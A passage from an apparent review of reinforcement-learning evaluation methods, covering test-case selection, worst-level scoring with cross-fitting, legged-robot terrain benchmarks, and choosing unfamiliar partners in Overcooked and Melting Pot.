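With two opponents and 20% of the programs held out, RPOSST clearly beat the next-best method on the hardest combinations in the 2017 data, but in the 2012 data it was only one of several methods with similarly low errors. The researchers attribute the 2017 result to RPOSST's freedom to weight the two opponents unequally. The set-up supports this explanation. The 12 tuning programs and four target distributions made 48 equally likely combinations, each more than 2% of the total, so the "worst 1%" was the single worst combination. RPOSST and minimax uniform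 were therefore minimizing the same error and differed only in the weights they could use.

The poker samples are small. There are only 66 ways to hold out two programs from 12, so 100 random draws must include repeats. The error bars show how the result varies among these 12 programs, but are little guide to how it would vary with others.

A larger experiment used Racing Arrows, a simple game invented for the study in which a follower tries to pass a slower leader. The researchers tuned on only 20 policies and held out the other 480. RPOSST was almost always among the best methods. Each policy in this game is just an angle, and the researchers spaced the angles evenly over the possible range, so even a small random panel probably covered most kinds of play. Twenty complex driving policies would be much less likely to do so.

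### Five games in place of 57

Researchers can choose test cases from existing results without an adversary. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) used published scores from 62 algorithms to find five Atari games that predict an algorithm's median score on the standard set of 57. They fitted a linear regression to each possible set of five and kept the set with the lowest prediction error.

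Their results suggest that customary choices can be poor. The seven games used in the paper that introduced the DQN algorithm predicted the median with a typical error of 39%. A single game, *Name This Game*, had an error of 27%, and the best set of five had an error of about 10%. *Pong* was a poor predictor, probably because most algorithms reach its maximum score. Games that require a lot of exploration were also poor predictors, because many algorithms did no better on them than random play.

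The 10% figure is probably too low, since the researchers used the same scores to pick the best of roughly four million sets and to measure its error. When they applied the five games to a later paper that was not in their data, the average error was 19%. They suggest that different game settings may have caused the larger error. The ranking of the paper's four algorithms stayed the same, except that two with nearly equal scores on the five games swapped places.

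A set of games chosen to predict the median score can do that well and still miss an important weakness. The five games are poor predictors of how an algorithm will do on games where exploration is hard, and Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about exploration to report results on those harder games separately.

### Keeping the cases that most policies fail

Most tools that search for failures target one policy, and it is often unclear whether the cases they find will be useful for testing another. Some of the cases may also be impossible to pass. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), which looks for weaknesses using a set of cases meant to be difficult for policies in general but passable by at least one.

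A test case in this study is a game state together with a number that fixes all later random events. A policy fails if its episode ends within ten steps. Let $O(x, \pi_j)$ be 1 if policy $j$ fails case $x$ and 0 if it passes. With a panel of $m$ policies, the difficulty score is

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{m} \displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x, \pi_j) & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if every policy fails} \end{cases}$$

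With 15 policies, a case that 14 of them fail scores 0.93, the highest possible score. If all 15 fail, the score is zero because there is no evidence that the case is solvable, although a policy outside the panel might still solve it.

Picking only the highest-scoring cases could fill the test with near-copies of one difficult situation, so MPTCS sorts the cases by two features: how much the panel's observations vary as the policies play from each case's starting state, and how uncertain the policies are about their actions. These features form a grid, and MPTCS keeps only the most difficult case in each cell, or "niche".

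### What the panel added in four small games

Betten and colleagues tested MPTCS on simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies per game with PPO and ranked them by normal score. They then assigned the best policies alternately to a selection panel and an evaluation set, so that the two groups were about equally strong. The 20 policies in the evaluation set played no part in choosing the test cases.

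The candidate cases came from a genetic algorithm and MDPFuzz. The genetic algorithm repeatedly made small changes to earlier cases and favoured the difficult ones. MDPFuzz is an existing tool that searches for failures of a single policy. The table compares cases chosen because one policy failed them with cases chosen using a panel of 15 policies. "Failure rate" is the average share of cases that the evaluation policies failed.

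| Game | Failure rate, one policy (MDPFuzz) | Change with panel (MDPFuzz) | One-policy cases confirmed solvable (MDPFuzz) | Change with panel (genetic algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | +5 points | 74% | +23 points |
| Breakout | 24% | +17 points | 63% | +15 points |
| Seaquest | 50% | +11 points | 89% | +14 points |
| Space Invaders | 88% | +6 points | 38% | +6 points |

The panel made the cases more difficult in every game. The improvement may be larger than these figures, because impossible cases raise the one-policy failure rate. In Space Invaders, 62% of the one-policy cases were not passed by any panel policy. If all of those are impossible, the evaluation policies failed only about 68% of the remaining cases, so the panel's true improvement was closer to 26 points than 6.

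Larger panels found more difficult cases, but with diminishing returns. The highest possible score is 0.50 with two policies, 0.80 with five, 0.93 with 15 and 0.95 with 20. The number of runs rises in proportion to the size of the panel, since every policy has to play every candidate case. With 200 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, a panel of 15 requires 3 million short runs. A panel of two was not necessarily better than a single policy, partly because the single-policy version could use 19 other policies to check whether its cases were solvable.

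The researchers also compared the niches with a simpler rule that kept the 2,500 most difficult cases. With niches, the number of distinct observations per case rose from 2.3 to about 31 in Space Invaders and by roughly 40% in Asterix and Seaquest. In Breakout it fell from 14.4 to 12.2, possibly because the game has only three actions and no randomness, and so little variety to find.

The results on Asterix show why this variety matters. Under the simpler rule, the 20 evaluation policies failed 95% of cases on average, and one policy accounted for 91% of all passes. That policy must therefore have passed about nine in ten cases, while the others passed almost none. It would have ranked far above the rest on this test, although all 20 scored similarly in normal play. With niches, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

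### Representative cases and difficult cases

The invented matrix shows how the two algorithms' choices differ. Suppose a result of at least 0.6 counts as a pass. Every policy passes A, so its difficulty is 0, while B has a difficulty of 2/3 and C has a difficulty of 1/3. MPTCS would therefore favor B and give A no credit, but RPOSST must include A to reproduce the full score.

A failure rate from MPTCS does not measure typical performance. In Seaquest, the evaluation policies failed 92% of the panel's cases from the genetic algorithm, even though they did well in normal games. The useful output is the list of failures, which developers can examine and try to fix.

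RPOSST has the opposite limitation and can leave out a test case that reveals a serious failure. Suppose that every policy on the panel crashes against one of 46 equally weighted opponents. Leaving that opponent out changes each policy's score by about two points at most, so RPOSST may leave it out. A developer might consider that crash the most important result in the matrix.

Difficult cases can also produce unreliable rankings, as research on language models shows. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a filter to remove questions that were easy for a chosen model. On one test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. When the filter used the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and small differences in the number of correct answers could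 change their ranking.

Choosing difficult test cases changes model rankings less when the models score above the level of guessing. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Justin Li (2026) studied the multiple-choice questions that remained after a panel of eight models and later reviewers had filtered a larger set. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order on the remaining questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets of the same size. But most of these models scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Among those that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than on random subsets.

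### When the policies on the panel are too alike

All 43 learned policies in the Gran Turismo experiment came from a single training run, and most were saved only 75 training epochs apart. The tuning policies therefore usually included versions saved shortly before or after a holdout policy. The experiment shows that RPOSST can score other versions from the same run, but not that two opponents would be enough to test a policy with a different driving style. If every policy on the panel handles a particular opponent equally well, that opponent will seem to add little information, even if future policies would struggle against it.

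The MPTCS experiments have the same weakness. Every policy, including those in the evaluation set, came from the same training script. The results show that the cases are difficult for other PPO policies trained in the same way, but not whether they are difficult for policies trained with another algorithm. A case that only another kind of policy could pass would score zero, and the algorithm would discard it. A habit shared by PPO policies could also be mistaken for a general difficulty. If ten nearly identical policies fail a case, they count as ten failures, even though they provide little more evidence than one.

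A panel can also bias scores against its own members. Li analyses filters that keep a question when few panel members answer it correctly. A member's vote matters only for borderline questions, which the filter removes if the member answers correctly and keeps otherwise, so voting can never raise the member's own score. On a set of programming tasks, voting lowered members' scores by an average of 4.07 points with a panel of eight and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family that had not voted also lost 0.66 points. Phang and colleagues similarly found that filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of models built from the same base model as the filter.

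MPTCS could lower or raise the scores of panel members. Like Li's filters, it is more likely to keep a case that a member fails, which lowers that member's score. But if every other member fails the case, MPTCS keeps it only because the last member passed it, which raises that member's score. Evaluators can avoid this bias by reporting scores only for policies outside the panel, as Betten and colleagues did.

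The two algorithms need different panels of policies. RPOSST benefits from policies of widely varying skill, because the test has to score weak candidates as well as strong ones. MPTCS needs strong policies that play differently, since a weak policy's failures are weak evidence that a case is difficult. For both algorithms, holding out a whole group, such as every policy from one algorithm or training run, would be a better check than holding out random policies. If an RPOSST test's error rises sharply for the held-out policies, or they easily pass the cases that MPTCS selected, the panel was too narrow.

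## Generated terrains and mazes: measuring the worst levels fairly

When a program can generate new levels, an evaluator can draw thousands at random and score each policy on those it handles worst, instead of picking a few by hand or using a panel of policies to find difficult ones. This kind of test has separated training methods that looked equally good on hand-made levels. However, a policy's lowest scores are partly due to bad luck, and the result still depends on which levels count as solvable and how difficult they are.

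### Training on levels that a program designs

In unsupervised environment design, a program generates an agent's training levels, such as mazes or patches of terrain, and the evaluator then tests the agent on levels it has not seen. The simplest approach, domain randomization, draws the training levels at random. Other methods choose levels based on the agent's performance, and many of them favor levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. PAIRED, for example, trains a level generator and a second agent, and rewards the generator for levels on which the second agent does better than the first. Impossible levels earn no reward because neither agent can succeed on them. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels and returns to those with the highest estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to these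 high-regret levels.

### From hand-designed mazes to the worst of 10,000

Researchers have usually tested these agents on a small set of hand-designed levels. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used 12 mazes in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. A version of PLR solved 64% of episodes on average and their best version of PAIRED solved 59%, which they consider comparable. PLR did better on nine mazes and PAIRED on the other three. A test on only three of these mazes could have favoured PAIRED, which has the higher average in 51 of the 220 possible sets of three.

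Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, make two objections to this custom. Hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so they say little about performance in general. They also fail to test the main claim made for environment design, which is that it produces agents that cope with the worst solvable levels. The researchers proposed a different test:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels on which the agent can reach the goal.
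2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Find the $\alpha$% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

The result estimates CVaR across levels. Each policy has its own worst levels, so two policies with the same score may fail on different ones. The researchers therefore also count how many levels one method solves more often than another.

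### Why bad luck looks like difficulty

Step 4 uses new episodes because some levels have low scores only by chance. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 0.5 on each of 2,000 levels, and the evaluator runs four episodes per level. The levels are equally hard for this policy, but their scores will vary.

| Successes in four episodes | Probability | Expected number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 125 |
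| 1 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 750 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 125 |

The worst quarter consists of 500 levels: the 125 with no successes and 375 of those with one. Their average success rate is

$$\frac{125 \times 0 + 375 \times 0.25}{500} = 0.1875$$

The evaluator would report about 0.19 for the worst quarter, even though the true rate is 0.5 everywhere. Extra episodes reduce the error slowly. The reported rate for the worst quarter would average 0.30 with 10 episodes per level and 0.44 with 100.

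Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, correct for this with cross-fitting. They run two passes of four episodes on every level. They rank the levels by the first pass and score the worst quarter on the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. A level that was merely unlucky in one pass will usually do better in the other. When they simulated the example above, scoring on the same episodes used for ranking gave 0.19, and cross-fitting gave 0.49, which differs from 0.5 by about as much as chance would produce.

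Fresh episodes and cross-fitting remove the same bias. With fresh episodes, an evaluator scoring the worst 1% of 10,000 levels needs to rerun only those 100 levels. Cross-fitting needs no episodes beyond the two passes, but it ranks the levels using only half of the data at a time.

The bias can also change which policy looks better. The table shows the expected scores for three invented policies, with many levels and four episodes per pass.

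| Policy | True worst quarter | Same episodes | Cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every level | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of levels, never on the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Succeeds 40% of the time on a quarter of levels, 60% on the rest | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

If the evaluator ranks and scores levels on the same episodes, all three policies look about equally fragile, although the first is far better than the second on its worst levels. Cross-fitting corrects this but overrates the third policy, because four episodes are too few to identify the harder levels reliably and many easier ones end up in the "worst" quarter. Scoring on fresh episodes also tends to make the worst levels look too easy, for the same reason. The only remedy for both methods is to rank the levels on more episodes.

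### What the worst levels revealed

Rutherford and colleagues introduced their test together with a new training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). They had found that PLR and ACCEL spent much of their training on levels the agent could already solve, with average success rates between 84% and 97%. SFL instead runs the current policy on random levels and picks those with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This product is largest when the agent succeeds half the time.

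In Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst random ones. In JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot finding its way past obstacles, the methods had similar averages over all 10,000 levels, but SFL again led on the worst. Every method solved the vast majority of the random levels, which left little room for their averages to differ (a ceiling effect). The new test mostly separated methods that had been tied, rather than overturning an earlier ranking.

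SFL's win deserves some caution because the same paper introduced both the method and the test. Extra tuning is unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers used fewer tuning runs for SFL in JaxNav (60) than for PLR (90) or ACCEL (270). The test also does not always favour SFL. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), written partly by the same researchers, used it to evaluate NCC, a method that learns how often to train on each level. On the worst Minigrid levels, a version of NCC that used true regret did much better than every other method, including SFL. That version had an unusual advantage, because calculating true regret requires the best possible return on each level, which is unknown in most tasks.

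Monette and colleagues left out the single-robot version of JaxNav because its results were "highly saturated". So even on a test of the worst levels, scores can approach the maximum once the methods are good enough.

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they generated instructions as well as mazes. Methods based on ACCEL and PLR had similar averages over a large random sample and similar final scores on 150 hand-designed problems, but those based on ACCEL did better on the worst random problems.

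### Five robots and no overall winner

Random levels can also mislead if the agent will face a different kind of level. Gilewicz and colleagues trained five simulated four-legged robots using 14 methods, with five seeds per method for each robot, or 350 training runs in all. The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot and W01-TEK, which a Polish university built. An episode counts as a success if the robot doesn't fall and ends far enough from where it started. The policies can't see the terrain.

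Eight numbers describe each level, including the slope, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps. To make a level easier, the researchers shrink these numbers towards their values on flat ground. If $\theta$ is the original level, the version with difficulty $d$ is

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}})$$

At $d = 0.25$, a 16-degree slope becomes a 4-degree one. The main test used 2,048 random levels at this difficulty. A second test used seven families of terrain that none of the methods trained on: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each family had four strengths, with 64 levels per strength.

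Besides ACCEL and SFL, four methods led at least one of the tests in the table below:

- Terrain-CL adapts a standard practice in legged robotics. It makes a patch of terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they cover too little ground.
- ACCEL-LP is a version of ACCEL that prefers levels on which the agent has recently improved.
- ACCEL-grow is a version of ACCEL that also makes terrain features larger over time.
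- PAIRED+BiBC is a version of PAIRED in which the two agents imitate each other.

The table shows the method with the highest success rate in each test.

| Robot | Random levels, $d = 0.25$ | Random levels, full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | Terrain-CL, 43.5% | ACCEL-grow, 59.0% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | Terrain-CL, 19.1% | Terrain-CL, 45.8% |
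| Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1% | ACCEL, 4.4% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL, 60.1% | Terrain-CL, 5.0% | SFL, 45.2% |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9% | PAIRED+BiBC, 5.0% at most | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2% |

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the leader on the main random levels was not the leader on held-out terrain. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance. On Go1, for example, ACCEL-LP beat Terrain-CL by only 1.7 points on random levels. But on held-out terrain it was 5.4 points behind, which is a significant difference. The change was largest on Barkour, where SFL was 29 points behind Terrain-CL on random levels and 2.4 points ahead on held-out terrain. (The benchmark's version of SFL is an approximation that adds SFL's scoring rule to PLR.)

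For each robot and set of levels, Gilewicz and colleagues identify a "top group": the best method and any that are not significantly worse. Across 20 such groups, Terrain-CL appears in 13 and ACCEL in 11, and no method appears in all of them. Domain randomization at full difficulty appears in none. There is also no clear winner when results are pooled across robots. On random levels, ACCEL and Terrain-CL tie for the best average rank, while ACCEL-LP has the highest interquartile mean, an average that ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

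A method can make the top group through inconsistent results as well as good ones. On W01-TEK, PAIRED+BiBC averaged 70.3% on the main random levels, but its seeds varied so much (a standard deviation of 26.4 points) that its average was not significantly different from the leader's 91.2%. DR-easy, which trains only on easy random levels, averaged 90.2% with little variation and missed the group. The rankings also depend on how long training lasts, since success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when it ended.

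The cross-fitted scores for the worst quarter add less than they appear to. Gilewicz and colleagues report that on every robot except Spot, each method in the top group for the worst quarter of the main random levels is also in the top group for the average. They conclude that the best methods on those robots do not sacrifice their hardest levels. On W01-TEK, however, domain randomization scored 84.6% on its "worst" quarter and 84.5% overall. A true worst quarter can't be better than the average, so the ranking of levels had hardly picked out harder ones. Chance strongly affects these episodes because the robots follow random speed and turning commands. On this robot, the worst-quarter score is little more than a second estimate of the average, so the two should agree.

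Comparing methods level by level needs a similar check. Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 episodes per method on each level. If two identical policies both succeed half the time, their measured success rates will typically differ by about nine percentage points on a level. The researchers therefore report the difference to expect from chance alone.

### Deciding which levels are solvable

A test of the worst levels also has to leave out impossible ones. Rutherford and colleagues count a level as solvable if the agent can reach the goal. In a maze with one agent, this depends only on the layout. For levels with four robots, the researchers checked each robot's path separately, which does not guarantee that the robots can get past one another in a narrow corridor.

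More complicated tasks are harder to check for solvability. In the problems that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues generate, an agent may have to unlock a door whose key exists but is out of reach. They point out that the only way to guarantee a solution may be to solve the problem while generating it.

There is no simple way to calculate whether a legged robot can cross a given patch of terrain. For an additional score at full difficulty, Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable if any run of any method succeeded on it in one pass. They then score every run on those levels using the other pass, so that a lucky success cannot both qualify a level and raise a score. The filter keeps even very difficult levels. With 70 runs per robot and four episodes per pass, there are 280 attempts per level, so a level on which every run succeeds only 1% of the time would qualify about 94% of the time.

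The drawback is that the set of levels depends on the methods in the comparison. Suppose the existing methods together can solve 50 of 100 levels, and one of them always passes 20 of those 50, for a score of 40%. If a new method solves 20 of the others, the older method's score falls to 20 out of 70, or 29%, although its policy has not changed. Like MPTCS, the filter would also discard levels that only a policy outside the comparison could pass.

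The filter hardly affects the ranking by average score within one comparison, because removing levels that nobody solves raises every score by about the same factor. On Go2 at full difficulty, it raised ACCEL from 4.4% to 8.6% and Terrain-CL from 3.0% to 5.9%. Both scores roughly doubled, which implies that the filter removed about half of the levels.

The filter would matter more for the worst quarter. If no run can solve about half of the Go2 levels, every method's true score on its worst quarter must be close to zero. Yet without the filter, Gilewicz and colleagues calculated a cross-fitted score of 2.1% for ACCEL. Most levels had no successes in four episodes, so the ranking could not separate impossible levels from difficult but solvable ones.

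Gilewicz and colleagues state that the solvable set depends on the runs they evaluated, and they compare these scores only within the same robot. The scores therefore can't be compared with those from a later study that uses different methods. A fixed, published list of solvable levels would allow that comparison. The evaluator could draw up the list using a policy that isn't being compared, such as one that can see the terrain.

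### Choosing a headline difficulty

Gilewicz and colleagues made $d = 0.25$ their headline difficulty because most of the robots rarely succeeded at full difficulty. On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method solved more than 5.0% of the full-difficulty levels. This is a good reason, since scores this low risk a floor effect, but the choice of difficulty also affects which methods look best.

On Barkour, DR-easy solved 59.5% of levels at the headline difficulty, close to Terrain-CL's 60.1%. At full difficulty, it solved 2.4%, less than half of Terrain-CL's 5.0%. A reader who saw only the headline result might conclude that training on easy random levels is enough for Barkour.

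The choice also affects the study's main finding. If the headline result had used full difficulty, the best method on random levels would have differed from the best method on held-out terrain for two robots, W01-TEK and Barkour, instead of three. On W01-TEK, the two methods were only 0.1 points apart on held-out terrain. The held-out levels may agree better with difficult random levels partly because they include features larger than any in training. Their trenches are up to 20 cm wide, while gaps in the training levels are at most 6 cm (the simulator scales both to the size of the robot). The held-out test therefore measures how well robots cope with more severe terrain as well as new kinds of terrain.

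Rutherford and colleagues saw a similar effect in Minigrid. When they reduced the maximum number of walls from 60 to 30, the methods performed very similarly, even on their worst levels. In JaxNav, however, SFL kept its lead when they halved the maximum obstacle density, probably because steering past even a few obstacles is difficult there.

A single difficulty is also unlikely to suit every robot. Gilewicz and colleagues set the range of terrain using W01-TEK, and at $d = 0.25$ all but one method solved more than 80% of the levels on that robot. On Spot, the 14 methods all solved between 14.1% and 17.9%. On Go1, a robot that never fell and followed its commands perfectly would still travel far enough only about 70% of the time. The leading scores of 61% to 64% were therefore near this maximum, which may explain why four methods were too close to separate.

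Gilewicz and colleagues explain why they chose the headline difficulty and publish the results at $d = 0.5$ and full difficulty, so readers can check whether the leading method changes with difficulty. Readers who see only the headline will miss this, and the extra results cannot recover differences that a floor or ceiling effect has hidden. Evaluators could avoid much of the problem by first running one baseline on each robot, choosing a difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time, and fixing that difficulty before they train the other methods. They should still report easier and harder levels, because a difficulty that suits the baseline may be too easy or too hard to separate the other methods.

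## Overcooked and Melting Pot: choosing unfamiliar partners

Unlike mazes and terrains, teammates react to the agent being tested. When agents share a task, the evaluator has to choose their partners as well as their surroundings, because a team that has only trained together can fail when an unfamiliar agent replaces one of its members. Researchers have tested agents in hand-written situations, with separately trained populations, and with partners selected because each needs a different kind of help. In one Overcooked kitchen, the same training method ranked first with one set of partners and fourth with another.

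### Why a partner is part of the test environment

Overcooked is a simulated cooking game, usually for two players. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. The team earns 20 points per soup. Suppose that one cook always follows a policy $\rho$ that depends only on the current state. For the other cook, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

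$$p_\rho(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $b$ is the partner's action. A new partner changes $\rho$, and so changes how the environment responds, much as a slippery floor would. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, describe other agents as "part of the environment" for this reason. They add that an agent may need to remember what its partner has done, since it cannot observe the partner's policy directly.

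In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and can settle on arbitrary habits, such as always walking clockwise around a counter, that work only if both cooks share them. Evaluators can detect this with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six layouts of Overcooked V2, a later version of the game. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged between 145 and 195 points with their training partners, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm.

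Chirra and colleagues point out that good cross-play scores are necessary but not sufficient. Two runs of one algorithm may work well together because they learned the same habits, which an outsider might not share.

### Three sources of strangers

Knott and colleagues borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers specify unusual inputs and the correct output for each. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of multi-agent games with unfamiliar trained agents, called bots. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit that generates partners and selects a varied subset.

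| Study | How they make partners | How they choose them | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knott and colleagues | Write a situation and the partner's role in it | Keep situations with one obviously correct response | 10 kinds of situation, with several versions of each | Share of runs passed, from 50 runs |
| Leibo and colleagues | Train bots to seek particular events, sometimes adding scripted rules | Pick the behaviors by hand and reject bots that don't show them | About 85 scenarios | Average return of the agents under test, rescaled |
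| Wang and colleagues | Train partners with random bonuses and penalties | Maximize the variety of help the partners need | 20 or 30 per Overcooked layout, from up to 194 candidates | Return as a share of the best response's return |

### Situations with one right answer

In one unit test, the partner is carrying soup and the agent is in the way, so the agent should move. In another, the partner stands still, as a person might after leaving the keyboard, and the agent should take over the cooking.

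None of the trained agents scored above 65%. The tests can be passed, since a hand-designed planning program scored 86% on unusual kitchen states, 95% on partner behavior and 75% on tests meant to require memory. But the program has almost no memory, so passing the memory tests doesn't show that an agent remembered what its partner did.

Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 other partners, ten that imitated recorded human play and ten that were versions of the planning program. The results often differed from the unit-test scores. Starting training episodes from states seen in human games raised the unit-test scores but left average reward unchanged or lower. Training with a mixture of imitators and planners raised average reward but left unit-test scores about the same as training with imitators alone. The researchers' explanation is that the 20 test partners,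 though new to the agent, came from the same two sources as its training partners.

The unit tests have their own selection bias. The researchers watched trained agents play, looked for weak points and turned some of them into tests, so the scores don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary games. They also left out situations with several reasonable responses, which may be where coordinating with a stranger is hardest. For example, an empty-handed partner could go for either a dish or an onion.

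### Melting Pot: meeting a population of strangers

In Melting Pot, a "substrate" is a game's map and rules, and a "background population" is a set of bots that the agents under test have never met. Together they make a scenario. Agents can train in the substrate as much as they like, but never with the bots. If $m$ of the players are the agents under test (the "focal" players), the score is their average return:

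$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Focal players are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, with bots filling the remaining places. The first version had 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

Many agents did well in training but poorly with unfamiliar partners. One game is based on the stag hunt, in which cooperating is rewarded only if others cooperate too. Agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well in training as self-interested ones, but their scores with unfamiliar partners were closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that did not cooperate could exploit them.

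A low score may also mean that nobody could have done well with those partners. To check, Agapiou and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenarios. They list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play. An exploiter trained with a different algorithm did well in five of these, so a failed exploiter does not prove that a scenario is unsolvable. At least three of the others are set in kitchens where the agent's partner never moves. One cook can complete the recipe alone, but this is hard to learn because the agents received no reward for intermediate steps. In these kitchens, a scripted solo cook would be a better check than another learned agent.

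In the cooking scenarios where the partner was a skilled chef, random play scored higher than every trained agent because it kept out of the chef's way. A reader who saw only the scores might mistake the random agent for a good teammate. Adding a baseline that stands still would help show how much of the score comes from the partner.

### What the contest rewarded

A 2023 contest tested entries on 51 new scenarios in four Melting Pot substrates. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8 of the 23 final teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winner used hand-written rules rather than learning, and these included a way to tell the team's own agents from the bots.

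Only the focal players' returns counted toward the score, and high-scoring teams often treated the bots poorly. In one territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then divided the land between them. The organizers had wanted to measure cooperation, and concluded they should have used several measures of social welfare. They also regretted averaging scores over substrates, which let teams win by excelling at a few. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyzes the entries by ability instead of by the single score.

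The final scores may also be too high. Teams received feedback on 12 of the 51 scenarios during a practice phase and could change their agents in response. Each team could then enter up to three versions, and the organizers counted whichever scored best in the final test. Scoring only scenarios without earlier feedback and allowing one entry per team would have removed both biases. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that tests language-model agents in unfamiliar social situations.

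### ZSC-Eval: selecting partners by the help they need

Two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. A cook who stands still and one who wanders about both leave all the work to the other player. Wang and colleagues therefore compare partners by their best responses, meaning the policies that earn the most with them. (RPOSST, by contrast, chooses racing opponents to reproduce a full score.) The method has six steps:

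1. Draw a random reward function, $r_w = r + \phi^\top w$. Here $r$ is the normal game reward, $\phi$ records events such as picking up an onion, and $w$ gives bonuses or penalties to at most three of them.
2. Train a partner on $r_w$ alongside a second agent that receives only $r$. The second agent is the approximate best response.
3. Discard the partner if the pair cannot deliver a single soup.
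4. Count the events in the best response's play to get a vector $\theta_i$, and calculate the similarity $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ for every pair of candidates.
5. Look for the set of partners whose similarity matrix has the largest determinant. The program draws sets repeatedly, with probability proportional to the determinant, and keeps the best.
6. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

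Suppose that there are four candidates and the evaluator wants two. The counts below are invented.

| Partner | Habit | Onions the best response loads | Soups the best response serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loads onions but never serves | 1 | 4 |
| B | Serves soup but never loads onions | 12 | 0 |
| C | Stands still | 6 | 2 |
| D | Wanders | 6 | 2 |

For A and B, the determinant is

$$K_{AA}K_{BB} - K_{AB}^2 = 17 \times 144 - 12^2 = 2{,}304$$

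The determinant is 576 for B with C or D, 484 for A with C or D, and 0 for C and D, which need identical help. The method picks A and B. An agent must then be able to do both jobs, but the test no longer includes a partner who does nothing. With only two kinds of event, every set of three partners has a determinant of zero, so selecting more partners requires a longer list of events. The evaluator writes that list, and partners who differ only in ways it leaves out will look the same.

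The score, called best-response proximity, divides the agent's return by the best response's return with the same partner:

$$\text{BR-Prox}_j = \frac{J(\pi, \pi_j)}{J(\text{BR}_j, \pi_j)}$$

If an agent earns 60 points with A and the best response earns 80, the agent scores 60/80 = 0.75. If it earns 30 with a novice version of A and the best response earns 40, it also scores 0.75. Average return would make the agent look worse with the novice, even though it earns the same share of the best response's points in both cases. A poorly trained best response would make the agent's score too high.

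Wang and colleagues combine the scores with an interquartile mean, which makes the result more stable but leaves out the partners with whom the agent performs worst. An evaluator interested in robustness should also report the scores with those partners.

### Do the selected partners stand in for people?

Wang and colleagues collected usable data from 145 people, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They published rankings for five training methods, which were self-play and four methods that train an agent with a varied group of partners (HSP, MEP, FCP and COLE). The table shows the rankings in the Counter Circuit kitchen. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

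| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Imitators of people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
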